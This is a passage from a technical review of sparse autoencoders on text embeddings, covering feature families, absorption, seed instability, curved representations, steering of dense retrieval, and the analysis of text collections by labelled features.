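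| Field | Features | F1 of family label | Correlation | Parent–child ratio | Co-activation ratio | Similarity ratio | Features in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
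| Machine learning | 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

The parent–child ratio compares how often children are active with their parent to how often they are active with one another. The next two columns compare pairs of features from the same family with pairs from different families. The co-activation ratio uses the normalised counts, while the similarity ratio also accounts for activation strength by summing the product of the two activations over the abstracts. A family is clean if its own label has an F1 score and a correlation that are both at least 0.8.

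Between 23% and 41% of features belong to a clean family, so most do not. Typical families are small, with five to seven members.

In the smallest machine-learning autoencoder, features in the same family had slightly less similar activations than features in different families (a similarity ratio of 0.89), which contradicts the block structure. The next autoencoder has a ratio of 1.07, which is almost no difference. These two autoencoders have the highest co-activation ratios in the table, but this is weaker evidence because the algorithm built the families from co-activation counts, so a ratio above 1 is expected.

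High parent–child ratios are also partly built in, because the parent is the most common feature in its family and common features are active alongside other features more often. If all the features were independent and the parent were five times as common as each child, the ratio would be 5. The ratios near 11 in astrophysics may well reflect a real hierarchy. The ratio of 1.22 in the largest machine-learning autoencoder means that children were active with one another almost as often as with their parent.

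The case for families is fairly good in astrophysics and mixed in machine learning. Whether families reveal the structure of the embedding space itself depends on how faithfully an autoencoder's features reflect that space. Most research on this question uses token vectors, so its relevance to embeddings has to be inferred.

### Absorption: broad features with gaps

A broad feature can fail to activate on texts that plainly have the property it seems to represent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in token vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter.

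A separate, narrower feature for the word "short" was active instead. It had *absorbed* the broad "starts with S" feature, and its direction included a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with that direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much. Clamping the "short" feature to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than clamping any other feature. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

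The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let p be the direction of the broad property and c that of the narrow one, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text with both properties has the vector p + c. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

| | Broad feature | Narrow feature | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 × p | 1 × c | 2 |
| With absorption | 0 × p | 1 × (c + p) | 1 |

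Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has half the L1 penalty. The broad feature still has to activate on texts with only the broad property. In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues made the broad property present in 25% of cases and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. In this setup, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The autoencoder they trained on this data learned the absorbed version. When the properties were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them correctly.

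A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including top-k ones and hundreds of public ones for Gemma. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

The same mechanism could affect abstracts. A periodicity feature could fail to activate on papers about quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars because a narrower feature for those oscillations already covers periodicity. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing.

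Absorption would also hide families. The family algorithm depends on parents being active together with their children, which full absorption prevents. In partial absorption, the parent stays active but weakly. In one version of the simulation, its activation fell from 1 to 0.22 when the child was active. Partial absorption would leave the co-activation count unchanged but lower the similarity of the activations, as seen in the two smaller machine-learning autoencoders. It could explain the ratio of 0.89, but a simpler explanation is that those families are poor, and the family statistics cannot distinguish between the two.

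Another result from the abstracts is consistent with absorption but does not prove it. With full absorption of one child, the cosine between a feature's encoder row and its direction falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, for both parent and child. In O'Neill and colleagues' largest autoencoder for machine-learning abstracts, the average cosine was 0.57. They attribute the difference to the encoder's need to filter out interference from overlapping features, which would also lower the cosine.

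### Different random seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same data can give different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two such autoencoders, trained on token vectors, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the feature directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

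In the small language model Pythia-160M, two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%. The shared fraction fell as the number of features or k increased, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for top-k ones.

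Many of the features found in only one run still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87, but the feature matched to it in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A high label score therefore does not indicate that a second run would find the same feature, and any single run misses features that people would find meaningful.

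Peng and colleagues' result for embeddings is more encouraging, since most features from dictionaries of about 4,000 recurred in larger ones. But these dictionaries were much smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, and Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, not ones trained from different seeds. O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoders use the top-k rule, which lowers agreement, but have few features, which raises it, so Paulo and Belrose's percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

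The features that fail to recur may also matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in another run. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing the vectors and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Together, though, they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur.

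For example, suppose one run learns three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can rebuild every point in the plane from non-negative activations. But each direction is 60° from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's criterion the two runs share no features.

### No single correct set of features

If the features were the basic units of the embedding space, a large enough autoencoder should find all of them, and none should be divisible into others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions, mainly on token vectors from GPT-2 Small.

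To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature added new information and rose if it duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already contained. Features whose highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with an autoencoder half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder had no similar feature.

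Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a vector represents one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features can describe every case, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active at a time. This is sparser but adds no information.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The more basic directions resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders of similar size.

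The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. In a test of meaning, GPT-4o-mini read the labels of the parts and tried to choose the matching feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The other four candidates were random features, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough to find the match.

Combined features are a problem for nearest-neighbour tracing. A "blue square" feature comes from both "blue" and "square", but the method assigns it to only one. This could partly explain why O'Neill and colleagues' two routes from the smallest autoencoder to the largest so often disagreed.

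### Circles and other curved shapes

So far, each feature has been a single direction that can be weak or strong, but some concepts may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a two-dimensional feature *reducible* if its axes can be rotated so that the two coordinates are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as two breeds of dog. Otherwise it is *irreducible*. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position.

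Engels and colleagues searched for such features in token vectors by grouping sparse autoencoder features whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilding the vectors from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Editing experiments in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles when they add days to a weekday or months to a month.

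O'Neill and colleagues applied the same projection to their feature families and found no circles. The abstracts lay along straight lines, each made up of abstracts that activated only one feature in the family. This shows that the families are not curved shapes, but the embeddings could still contain some. Features that each cover a separate arc of a circle would rarely be active together, so the family algorithm would not link them.

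In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders represent such shapes, which they call manifolds. They used token vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and five types of autoencoder. An autoencoder could *capture* a circle with two or three features that are active together everywhere on it, or *tile* the circle, with each feature covering one stretch. The autoencoders they tested did something in between, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features covered overlapping stretches, and reconstructing a shape well took far more features than the shape had dimensions. Among the features representing calendar years, for example, some were active according to the year's last digit and others according to its decade.

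To find the features that belong together, they fitted a model from physics to the pattern of active and inactive features. With sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, the probability of a pattern is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The numbers hᵢ account for how common each feature is. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features are active together more than their frequencies and their links to other features would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong value of either sign suggests that they belong to the same shape, so this method can find tiled circles that the family algorithm would miss.

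In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, this method and a simple co-activation measure both separated the three groups, but the cosine similarity of the directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did not. This result supports O'Neill and colleagues' decision to build families from co-activation.

Engels and colleagues reported that adding a time of day moved a weekday's vector towards a neighbouring day, as if the positions between days on the circle represented the times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on token vectors, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vectors by similar amounts. Moving a weekday's vector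 halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event.

They also moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven features with labels such as "Wednesday" would describe that arrangement quite well but would leave out the order of the days. The result does not show whether separate features would also work for colours or temperatures, which have meaningful values in between.

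Colours are also the only example here with evidence from whole-text embeddings. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that OpenAI's large embedding model arranges colours in a cycle of hues. If so, editing a single colour feature could push an embedding away from the cycle. For example, if the cycle is a circle of radius 1, starting with the colour at 0° and adding a vector of length 1 that points to the colour at 90° gives a vector at 45° with a length of 1.41. The result has the hue halfway between the two colours but lies outside the circle, where the model places no colours.

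## Changing search results by editing a query's features

Many search engines compare embeddings instead of keywords. They compute an embedding for every document in advance, embed each query with the same model, and return the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. This finds documents that share the query's meaning even if they don't share its words. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) points out that users of a keyword search can see which words matched and replace them. An embedding gives users nothing comparable to adjust, so they have less control over the results.

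Labelled features could give users back some of this control. A user who gets too many results about surgery could turn down the surgery feature and turn up the exercise feature, without finding the right words. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, propose a "control panel" of such features for recommendations, and *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) applies the idea to music search.

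The effect of an edit on the ranking is simple to calculate. Let q be the query, d a document and w the direction of the chosen feature. Raising the feature by δ changes the dot product of query and document to

(q + δw)·d = q·d + δ(w·d)

The edit also changes the query's length, but this affects all documents equally and doesn't change their order. Apart from that, each document's score changes in proportion to w·d, which measures how far the document points in the feature's direction. Suppose a general guide to back pain scores 0.82 for a query and an article on exercises for back pain scores 0.79. If their values of w·d for an exercise feature are 0.05 and 0.20, raising the feature by 0.3 gives 0.835 and 0.85, and the article moves ahead. A document's score can also rise without the document containing the feature, if it has other features whose directions overlap with w.

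### Recognising an edit from the search results

O'Neill and colleagues tested such edits with the autoencoders they had trained on scientific abstracts. They retrieved the ten most similar papers for each of 100 real literature queries, 50 in astrophysics and 50 in machine learning. Then they set one randomly chosen active feature of the query to zero and raised an unrelated, inactive one to a value between 0 and 5. A language model compared the ten papers retrieved before the edit with the ten retrieved after it, and picked the raised or lowered feature from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same two changes.

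Larger edits are easier to recognise but take the query further from its original meaning, so O'Neill and colleagues compared feature edits with rewriting at equal cosine similarity between the old and new query. At a similarity of 0.75, feature edits gave about 20% higher accuracy. *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, a workshop version by Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, reports a gain of about 10%.

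A drop in similarity to 0.75 is a large change. An edit at right angles to the query's embedding has to be 0.88 times as long as that embedding to cause it. Matching the two methods by cosine similarity may also be unfair. Rewriting changes a query's wording and length, which can move its embedding without changing its subject, whereas a feature edit moves the embedding only along the chosen directions. However, O'Neill and colleagues' formula adds the edit to the reconstructed query, so feature edits lose some similarity to reconstruction error, while rewriting does not.

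The experiment used only features whose labels scored above 0.9 on both F1 and correlation. With three active and three inactive abstracts per label, one mistake lowers F1 to 0.86 or less, so a label could pass only if all six predictions were correct. This excludes most bad labels, though a mediocre one can still pass by luck. A user browsing the full list of features should expect worse results.

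O'Neill and colleagues also edited whole feature families, changing every member by the same amount. The language model identified these edits about as accurately as edits to single features, but family edits outperformed rewriting the query only when they lowered the features. One possible reason is that raising a general concept does not require raising all of its narrower versions. For example, a query about neural networks in general gains little from raising the features for image recognition, translation and robotics all at once.

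This does not show that the new results were useful, because the language model judged whether it could recognise the change, not whether the papers still answered the query. The workshop abstract reports that retrieval quality held up, but gives no figure. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) notes that the longer paper does not study the question.

### Search accuracy after reconstruction

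Kang and colleagues did measure search accuracy, using embeddings from BGE, a widely used open model, and MS MARCO, a standard test collection of 8.8 million passages. They suspected that minimising reconstruction error alone would not be enough, because it treats each embedding separately, while search depends on the positions of queries and documents relative to one another. They therefore added a second loss. For each query, it converts the similarity scores of 16 relevant documents into probabilities:

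P(q, d) = exp(q·d) / Σ exp(q·d′)

The loss is the KL divergence between these probabilities and the ones computed from the reconstructed embeddings, so it penalizes the autoencoder for changing how the documents compare.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. It is 1 if the first relevant result is always in first place and 0.5 if it is always in second. The autoencoder keeps 128 active features per text.

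| Vectors used for search | MS MARCO | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.3605 | 0.3699 |
| Reconstructed embeddings | 0.3455 | 0.3407 |
| Feature activations, compared directly | 0.3306 | 0.2981 |

Reconstruction reduced accuracy by 4% on MS MARCO and by 8% on collections the autoencoder had not seen in training. Without the second loss, searching directly with the activations scored only 0.2760 on MS MARCO.

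To test control, Kang and colleagues first found each query's most active feature and raised it in all the relevant documents. With the largest edits, the mean reciprocal rank reached the maximum of 1.0. They also edited the query, raising the features most active in the relevant documents. Moderate edits improved the results, but stronger ones made them worse. Bouchacourt and Brison call this design closed-loop, because the relevant documents are used both to choose the edit and to measure its success. Raising one of the query's features in the relevant documents will naturally move them up the ranking. A real user doesn't know which documents are relevant, and has to find a useful feature by reading labels.

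The second test is closer to real use. Kang and colleagues wrote questions that could be answered from two perspectives, raised a feature for one perspective, and counted how many of the top five results matched that perspective. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising a feature about employment increased the count from two to three, and raising a feature about learning increased it from three to five. Across the ten edits they list, for BGE and a second embedding model, the total rose from 16 of 50 results to 39 of 50. One edit, to a feature about energy and healing, had no effect. These are selected examples with no comparison to random features, and Kang and colleagues warn that an edit may not always have the desired effect.

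Many of the labels would also be hard to use. Kang and colleagues used a tool to find the words most responsible for each feature's activation, then had GPT-4o-mini summarise the tool's output. For the query "best wr in nfl history", about wide receivers in American football, one of the top features is labelled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the tool's output. A passage about divorce lawyers' fees activated a feature labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". That feature probably responds to the word "court" in both senses, so a user who raised it to find legal documents might also get documents about tennis.

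### Explaining and indexing by features

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested whether labels help people understand a search model. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on MS MARCO embeddings from SimLM, a search model, and had a language model label the features. In one test, human annotators saw the labels and activations for one passage and had to pick that passage out of ten. They were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though the other nine passages were random and so easy to rule out.

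In a harder test, annotators predicted which of two passages SimLM ranked higher for a query, given the passages and their features. Their accuracy was between 90.3% and 93.8%, against 50% for guessing. They could often get this right by choosing the more relevant passage. But in one version of the test, SimLM had left the passage with the correct answer out of its top 1,000 and included the wrong one. Choosing by relevance would usually fail here, yet the annotators were right 92.1% of the time. This is the best evidence that people can learn something about the search model from the labels, including its mistakes.

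Park and colleagues had to choose between clearer features and more accurate reconstruction. They gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 85.9% of the time with an average of 32 active features per text, but only 76.4% with 128. Search was more accurate with more features. The mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten results, was 0.328 for embeddings reconstructed from 32 features and 0.371 for those from 128, compared with 0.411 for the original embeddings.

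They then built a search index from the features. A keyword index lists the documents that contain each word, and Park and colleagues made the equivalent list for each feature. Their scoring formula adapts BM25, the standard formula for keyword search. Leaving out its adjustments for repetition and length, the score of a document is

score = Σ (activation in query) × (activation in document) × (rarity of feature)

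where the sum covers only features active in both. On the same measure, the index scored 0.343 with about 23 features per passage and 0.368 with about 65. BM25 on words scored 0.183. The larger index came close to the 0.371 of the reconstructed embeddings, but stayed below the original 0.411.

Such a score is easier to explain than the dot product of two embeddings, in which every feature of the query interacts with every feature of the document whose direction overlaps with its own. In the index, each shared feature adds a separate amount to the score, so setting a feature to zero in the query removes exactly its amount.

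Bouchacourt and Brison use this to explain medical search results. They trained an autoencoder on medical queries and documents, with a loss that pulls a query's activations towards those of its relevant documents. Their example query is "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" The table compares a highly relevant passage, ranked first, with an irrelevant one, ranked sixth. The last two columns show each passage's activation multiplied by the query's, assuming the published values are already scaled for cosine similarity.

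| Feature label | Query | First passage | Sixth passage | Adds to first | Adds to sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

The first passage ranks higher mainly because it matches both main subjects of the question more strongly. The fourth label may be too narrow, since nothing in the question concerns a pandemic and the feature may respond to the impact of events or illnesses more generally. A user who trusted the label might turn the feature down and lose part of the question's meaning.

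### Removing language from multilingual search

*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to correct a bias towards documents in the query's language. In a multilingual collection, an embedding model may favour these documents even when those in other languages answer the query better. On Belebele, a set of passages translated into many languages, Chinese queries to multilingual-e5-large returned an average of 17.4 irrelevant passages in the top 20, of which 17.0 were in Chinese.

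Kim and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the model's embeddings and counted how often each feature was active in each of ten languages. They chose the features to remove from these counts alone, without labels. For a text in a given language, they clamped to zero every feature active in at least 99.9% of texts in that language and in no other, along with every feature that reached this level in two or more languages. They applied this to both queries and documents. They also tested embeddings that had gone through the autoencoder without an edit, which separates the effect of the edit from that of reconstruction. The scores are nDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results:

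| Embedding model | Version | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | Original | 0.5359 | 0.7141 |
| | Reconstructed, no edit | 0.5414 | 0.7196 |
| | Language features removed | 0.6534 | 0.8613 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | Original | 0.5401 | 0.7408 |
| | Reconstructed, no edit | 0.5405 | 0.7530 |
| | Language features removed | 0.5432 | 0.7556 |

For the first model, nearly all of the gain comes from the edit. On Belebele, Chinese queries improved most, from 0.340 to 0.695, while Russian queries barely changed. The number of irrelevant Chinese passages returned for Chinese queries fell from 17.0 to 5.3. Editing takes about an eighteenth of the time needed to embed a text again. For the second model, the gains are very small, and most of the improvement on XQuAD comes from reconstruction alone.

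The evidence that the removed features represent language is weaker. Removing only those specific to one language lowered the Belebele score from its unedited value to 0.5176. The improvement depended on also removing features that are almost always active in several languages. Kim and colleagues suggest that these reflect shared scripts or ways of splitting words into tokens. They may also form a large common component of the embeddings, but removing the dominant directions with an older statistical method raised the score only to 0.5391, so the choice of features matters.

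The autoencoder is also barely sparse, with about 3,450 features active for each embedding of 1,024 numbers. Because there are more active directions than dimensions, many different sets of activations give the same embedding, so a single activation means little on its own. The results are also very sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the Belebele score to 0.4817, and at 99.5% the score fell to 0.0874, because the edit then removed features needed to compare meanings.

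### Clamping one feature of a query

*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Wonseok Shin and Songkuk Kim, makes the stronger claim that clamping a feature removes one concept "without affecting other semantic components". The autoencoder has 12,288 features, keeps 32 of them per sentence, and explains 92.6% of the variance in E5 embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences.

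The main example is the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." The top results were originally about safety and equipment maintenance. When Shin and Kim clamped a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about regulations and permits moved up, including one about rest breaks for drivers.

However, the edit does more than clamp features. Shin and Kim compute the edited query from the activations alone, which discards the reconstruction error, so the query would change even if they clamped nothing. They do not show the results for that case. The error accounts for 7.4% of the variance. If the 32 active features are roughly at right angles and share the other 92.6% equally, each accounts for 2.9%. Discarding the error then removes about two and a half times as much variance as clamping an average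 feature, though a feature central to the query would be stronger than average.

Three further examples hint that this matters. Each lists the top five results before and after an edit, and in each, one sentence appears in both lists:

| Clamped feature | Sentence in both lists | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping Activities | Mike Powell, holder of the long jump world record | 0.8445 | 0.8495 |
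| Bridge Infrastructure | Plans revised to meet new federal standards | 0.8601 | 0.8763 |
| Climate Change Awareness | A rewrite of UK energy policy | 0.8434 | 0.8574 |

All three similarities rose. The second sentence became more similar to the query because removing a part of the query unrelated to that sentence shortens the query vector but leaves the dot product the same, so the cosine goes up. The first sentence is about a long jumper, so removing a jumping feature should, if anything, have made it less similar. It probably became more similar because the edit also dropped the reconstruction error, which would raise the similarity of every sentence unrelated to that error.

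The results still moved broadly in the intended direction. After the jumping edit, most of the top sentences were about records in other sports. But four chosen queries can't establish precision, and Shin and Kim don't report measuring side effects. They could have added the reconstruction error back, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, then checked which other activations changed and whether search accuracy fell on queries with known answers.

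### Building the search model on sparse features

These methods all add an autoencoder to a finished embedding model, so they must either keep the reconstruction error or lose information. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by training a search model, SPLARE, that uses features from the start and never reconstructs an embedding.

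SPLARE takes the token vectors from layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B and passes them through the encoder of a public sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features. If wᵢⱼ is the value of feature j on token i, the weight of that feature for the whole text is

uⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(wᵢⱼ))

Taking the maximum keeps a feature that is strong on a single word, which averaging would dilute. The logarithm stops a few very strong features from dominating. SPLARE then keeps at most 40 features for a query and 400 for a document, and scores the pair by the dot product of their weights. Formal and colleagues trained the language model to match the rankings of a slower model that reads the query and document together, and left the autoencoder unchanged.

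Formal and colleagues compared SPLARE with an otherwise identical model that uses the words and word pieces of Llama's vocabulary instead of features. When trained only on English, both scored 52.9 out of 100 on English search. SPLARE did better on multilingual search (56.3 against 54.3), which fits the idea that many features represent the same concept in different languages. It did worse on computer code (55.1 against 57.3) and chemistry (70.0 against 75.9). For code, Formal and colleagues found that the most active features were too generic.

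A version trained on many languages can compete with ordinary embedding models, though not with the best of them. The last column covers searches of English documents with queries in languages that have little training data:

| Model | English | Multilingual | Rare languages to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 58.0 | 59.3 | 18.8 |
| SPLARE | 59.3 | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| SPLARE without the limits of 40 and 400 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 61.4 |
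| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 69.4 | 70.9 | – |

The gap to Qwen3 is 8.6 points on multilingual search. Training may explain some of it, since Formal and colleagues used only public data and none of the synthetic examples common in leading models. The limits on active features lower the score by another 1.5 points but make search fast. Finding the best matches among 8.8 million passages takes about 5 milliseconds, not counting the time to process the query.

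Since the score is a sum over shared features, a user could remove one feature from a query without changing what the others contribute. Formal and colleagues use the sum to explain rankings, with labels from Neuronpedia. For a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule, SPLARE ranked the correct English document fourth, while the vocabulary model ranked it 23rd. The features that contributed to the match included mentions of India (8.7% of the score), colonial powers (6.6%) and military casualties (6.5%). But 7.5% came from a feature labelled "descriptions that contrast traditional experiences with unique local accommodation", and 4.4% from one about corporate structure. These labels may have been poor to begin with, or training may have made them inaccurate. Training changed the language model that supplies the autoencoder's input but not the autoencoder itself, so a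 feature may no longer respond to the texts its label describes.

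## Labelled features for analysing collections of text

Features can describe a whole collection of texts, as well as help to rewrite a single sentence or adjust a single query. If a program records which features are active in each document, every document gets a list of named properties, and an analyst can count, compare and group documents by property. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* likens the features to tags.

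In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four tasks: finding differences between collections, finding correlations between properties, clustering documents, and retrieving documents with a given property.

### From a document to a list of properties

Jiang and colleagues pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model they call the reader. An autoencoder with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire trained on chatbot conversations, turns the reader's token vectors into feature activations. The reader only has to process the text, so the documents can come from people or from any other model.

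To get one list per document, they take each feature's highest activation on any of the document's n tokens:

vⱼ = max(zⱼ₁, zⱼ₂, …, zⱼₙ)

Taking the maximum activation across a document's tokens, as in the search model SPLARE, preserves features that are strong on a single word. But it makes long documents appear to have more properties than short ones. For example, a feature that activates by mistake on one token in 10,000 would appear in about 1% of documents with 100 tokens and 18% of documents with 2,000.

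Goodfire's labels cover 61,521 of the features. When a feature matters to a result, Jiang and colleagues often have Gemini 2.5 Flash write a new label for it. The model reads ten documents in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it is inactive, then describes what distinguishes the active ones. This fits the label to the collection, which helps because the same label may not suit every collection. When O'Neill and colleagues compared astrophysics and machine learning, they found that nearly the same direction had unrelated labels in the two fields.

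### Differences between collections

To compare two collections, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each that have a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. With several collections, they subtract the highest share in any other collection from the share in the one of interest. They relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model condenses these into at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge then checks every document for each hypothesised property.

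The first test used collections with known differences. The top five features scored an average of 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for tones of voice, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the true difference. GPT-5, which read the two collections directly, scored 0.90 and 0.78, so features had no clear advantage when the difference was simple.

The harder comparisons set one chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts against those of nine others. Grok-4 stood out for asking users for more context, which it did in 46 percentage points more of its answers than the next model. It also often acknowledged that it might have misunderstood the question. As baselines, a language model listed the differences between answers to each prompt, and then either summarised or clustered its lists. These baselines found similar traits in Grok-4, including its offers of further help and its attention to ambiguity.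 On average, though, their hypotheses described smaller differences, and they used more tokens:

| Comparison | Features | Model with summaries | Model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without an added system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

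The saving is largest with many chatbots because the activations for each answer can be reused, whereas the baselines must process the answers again for every comparison. In comparisons between two collections, the baselines' hypotheses covered the distinctive answers as well as the features did, or slightly better.

The last row concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems. When the system prompt said the model was being evaluated, the share of its answers containing a structured, step-by-step analysis rose by 22 percentage points. When the prompt instead said the model was deployed in production, the share with a very similar property rose by 18 points. Mentioning an evaluation therefore explains little of the change.

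### Correlations between properties

An unexpected correlation can reveal a bias or an accident of how someone assembled the data. Jiang and colleagues measure it by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) ) / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The NPMI is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. If 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and 40 contain emojis, including all 10 in Croatian, the NPMI is 0.70. Only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings are kept, to exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

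With 65,536 features there are about two billion pairs, and some will be active in the same documents by chance. For example, if 10,000 features were each active in two random documents out of 1,000, about 100 pairs would have the maximum NPMI of 1. Candidate pairs therefore need to be checked against the documents. Jiang and colleagues had a judge decide where each property really occurred and recomputed the NPMI. The recomputed values were generally higher than those for pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model.

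In separate tests, they also hid ten artificial documents among 990 ordinary ones: Croatian texts full of emojis, baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The features recovered every pattern. A language model given the whole collection found the patterns in some orderings of the documents and missed them in others. In a larger test with ten batches of 1,000 documents, when 1% of the documents had the pattern, the model detected the baseball pattern in all ten batches but the Croatian pattern in only one.

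In real internet comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, a large mixed collection used to train language models, question-and-answer features occurred with software features because a major source is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Both results are unsurprising, and an analyst still has to read through many pairs of features to find a surprising one.

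### Clustering and retrieval by property

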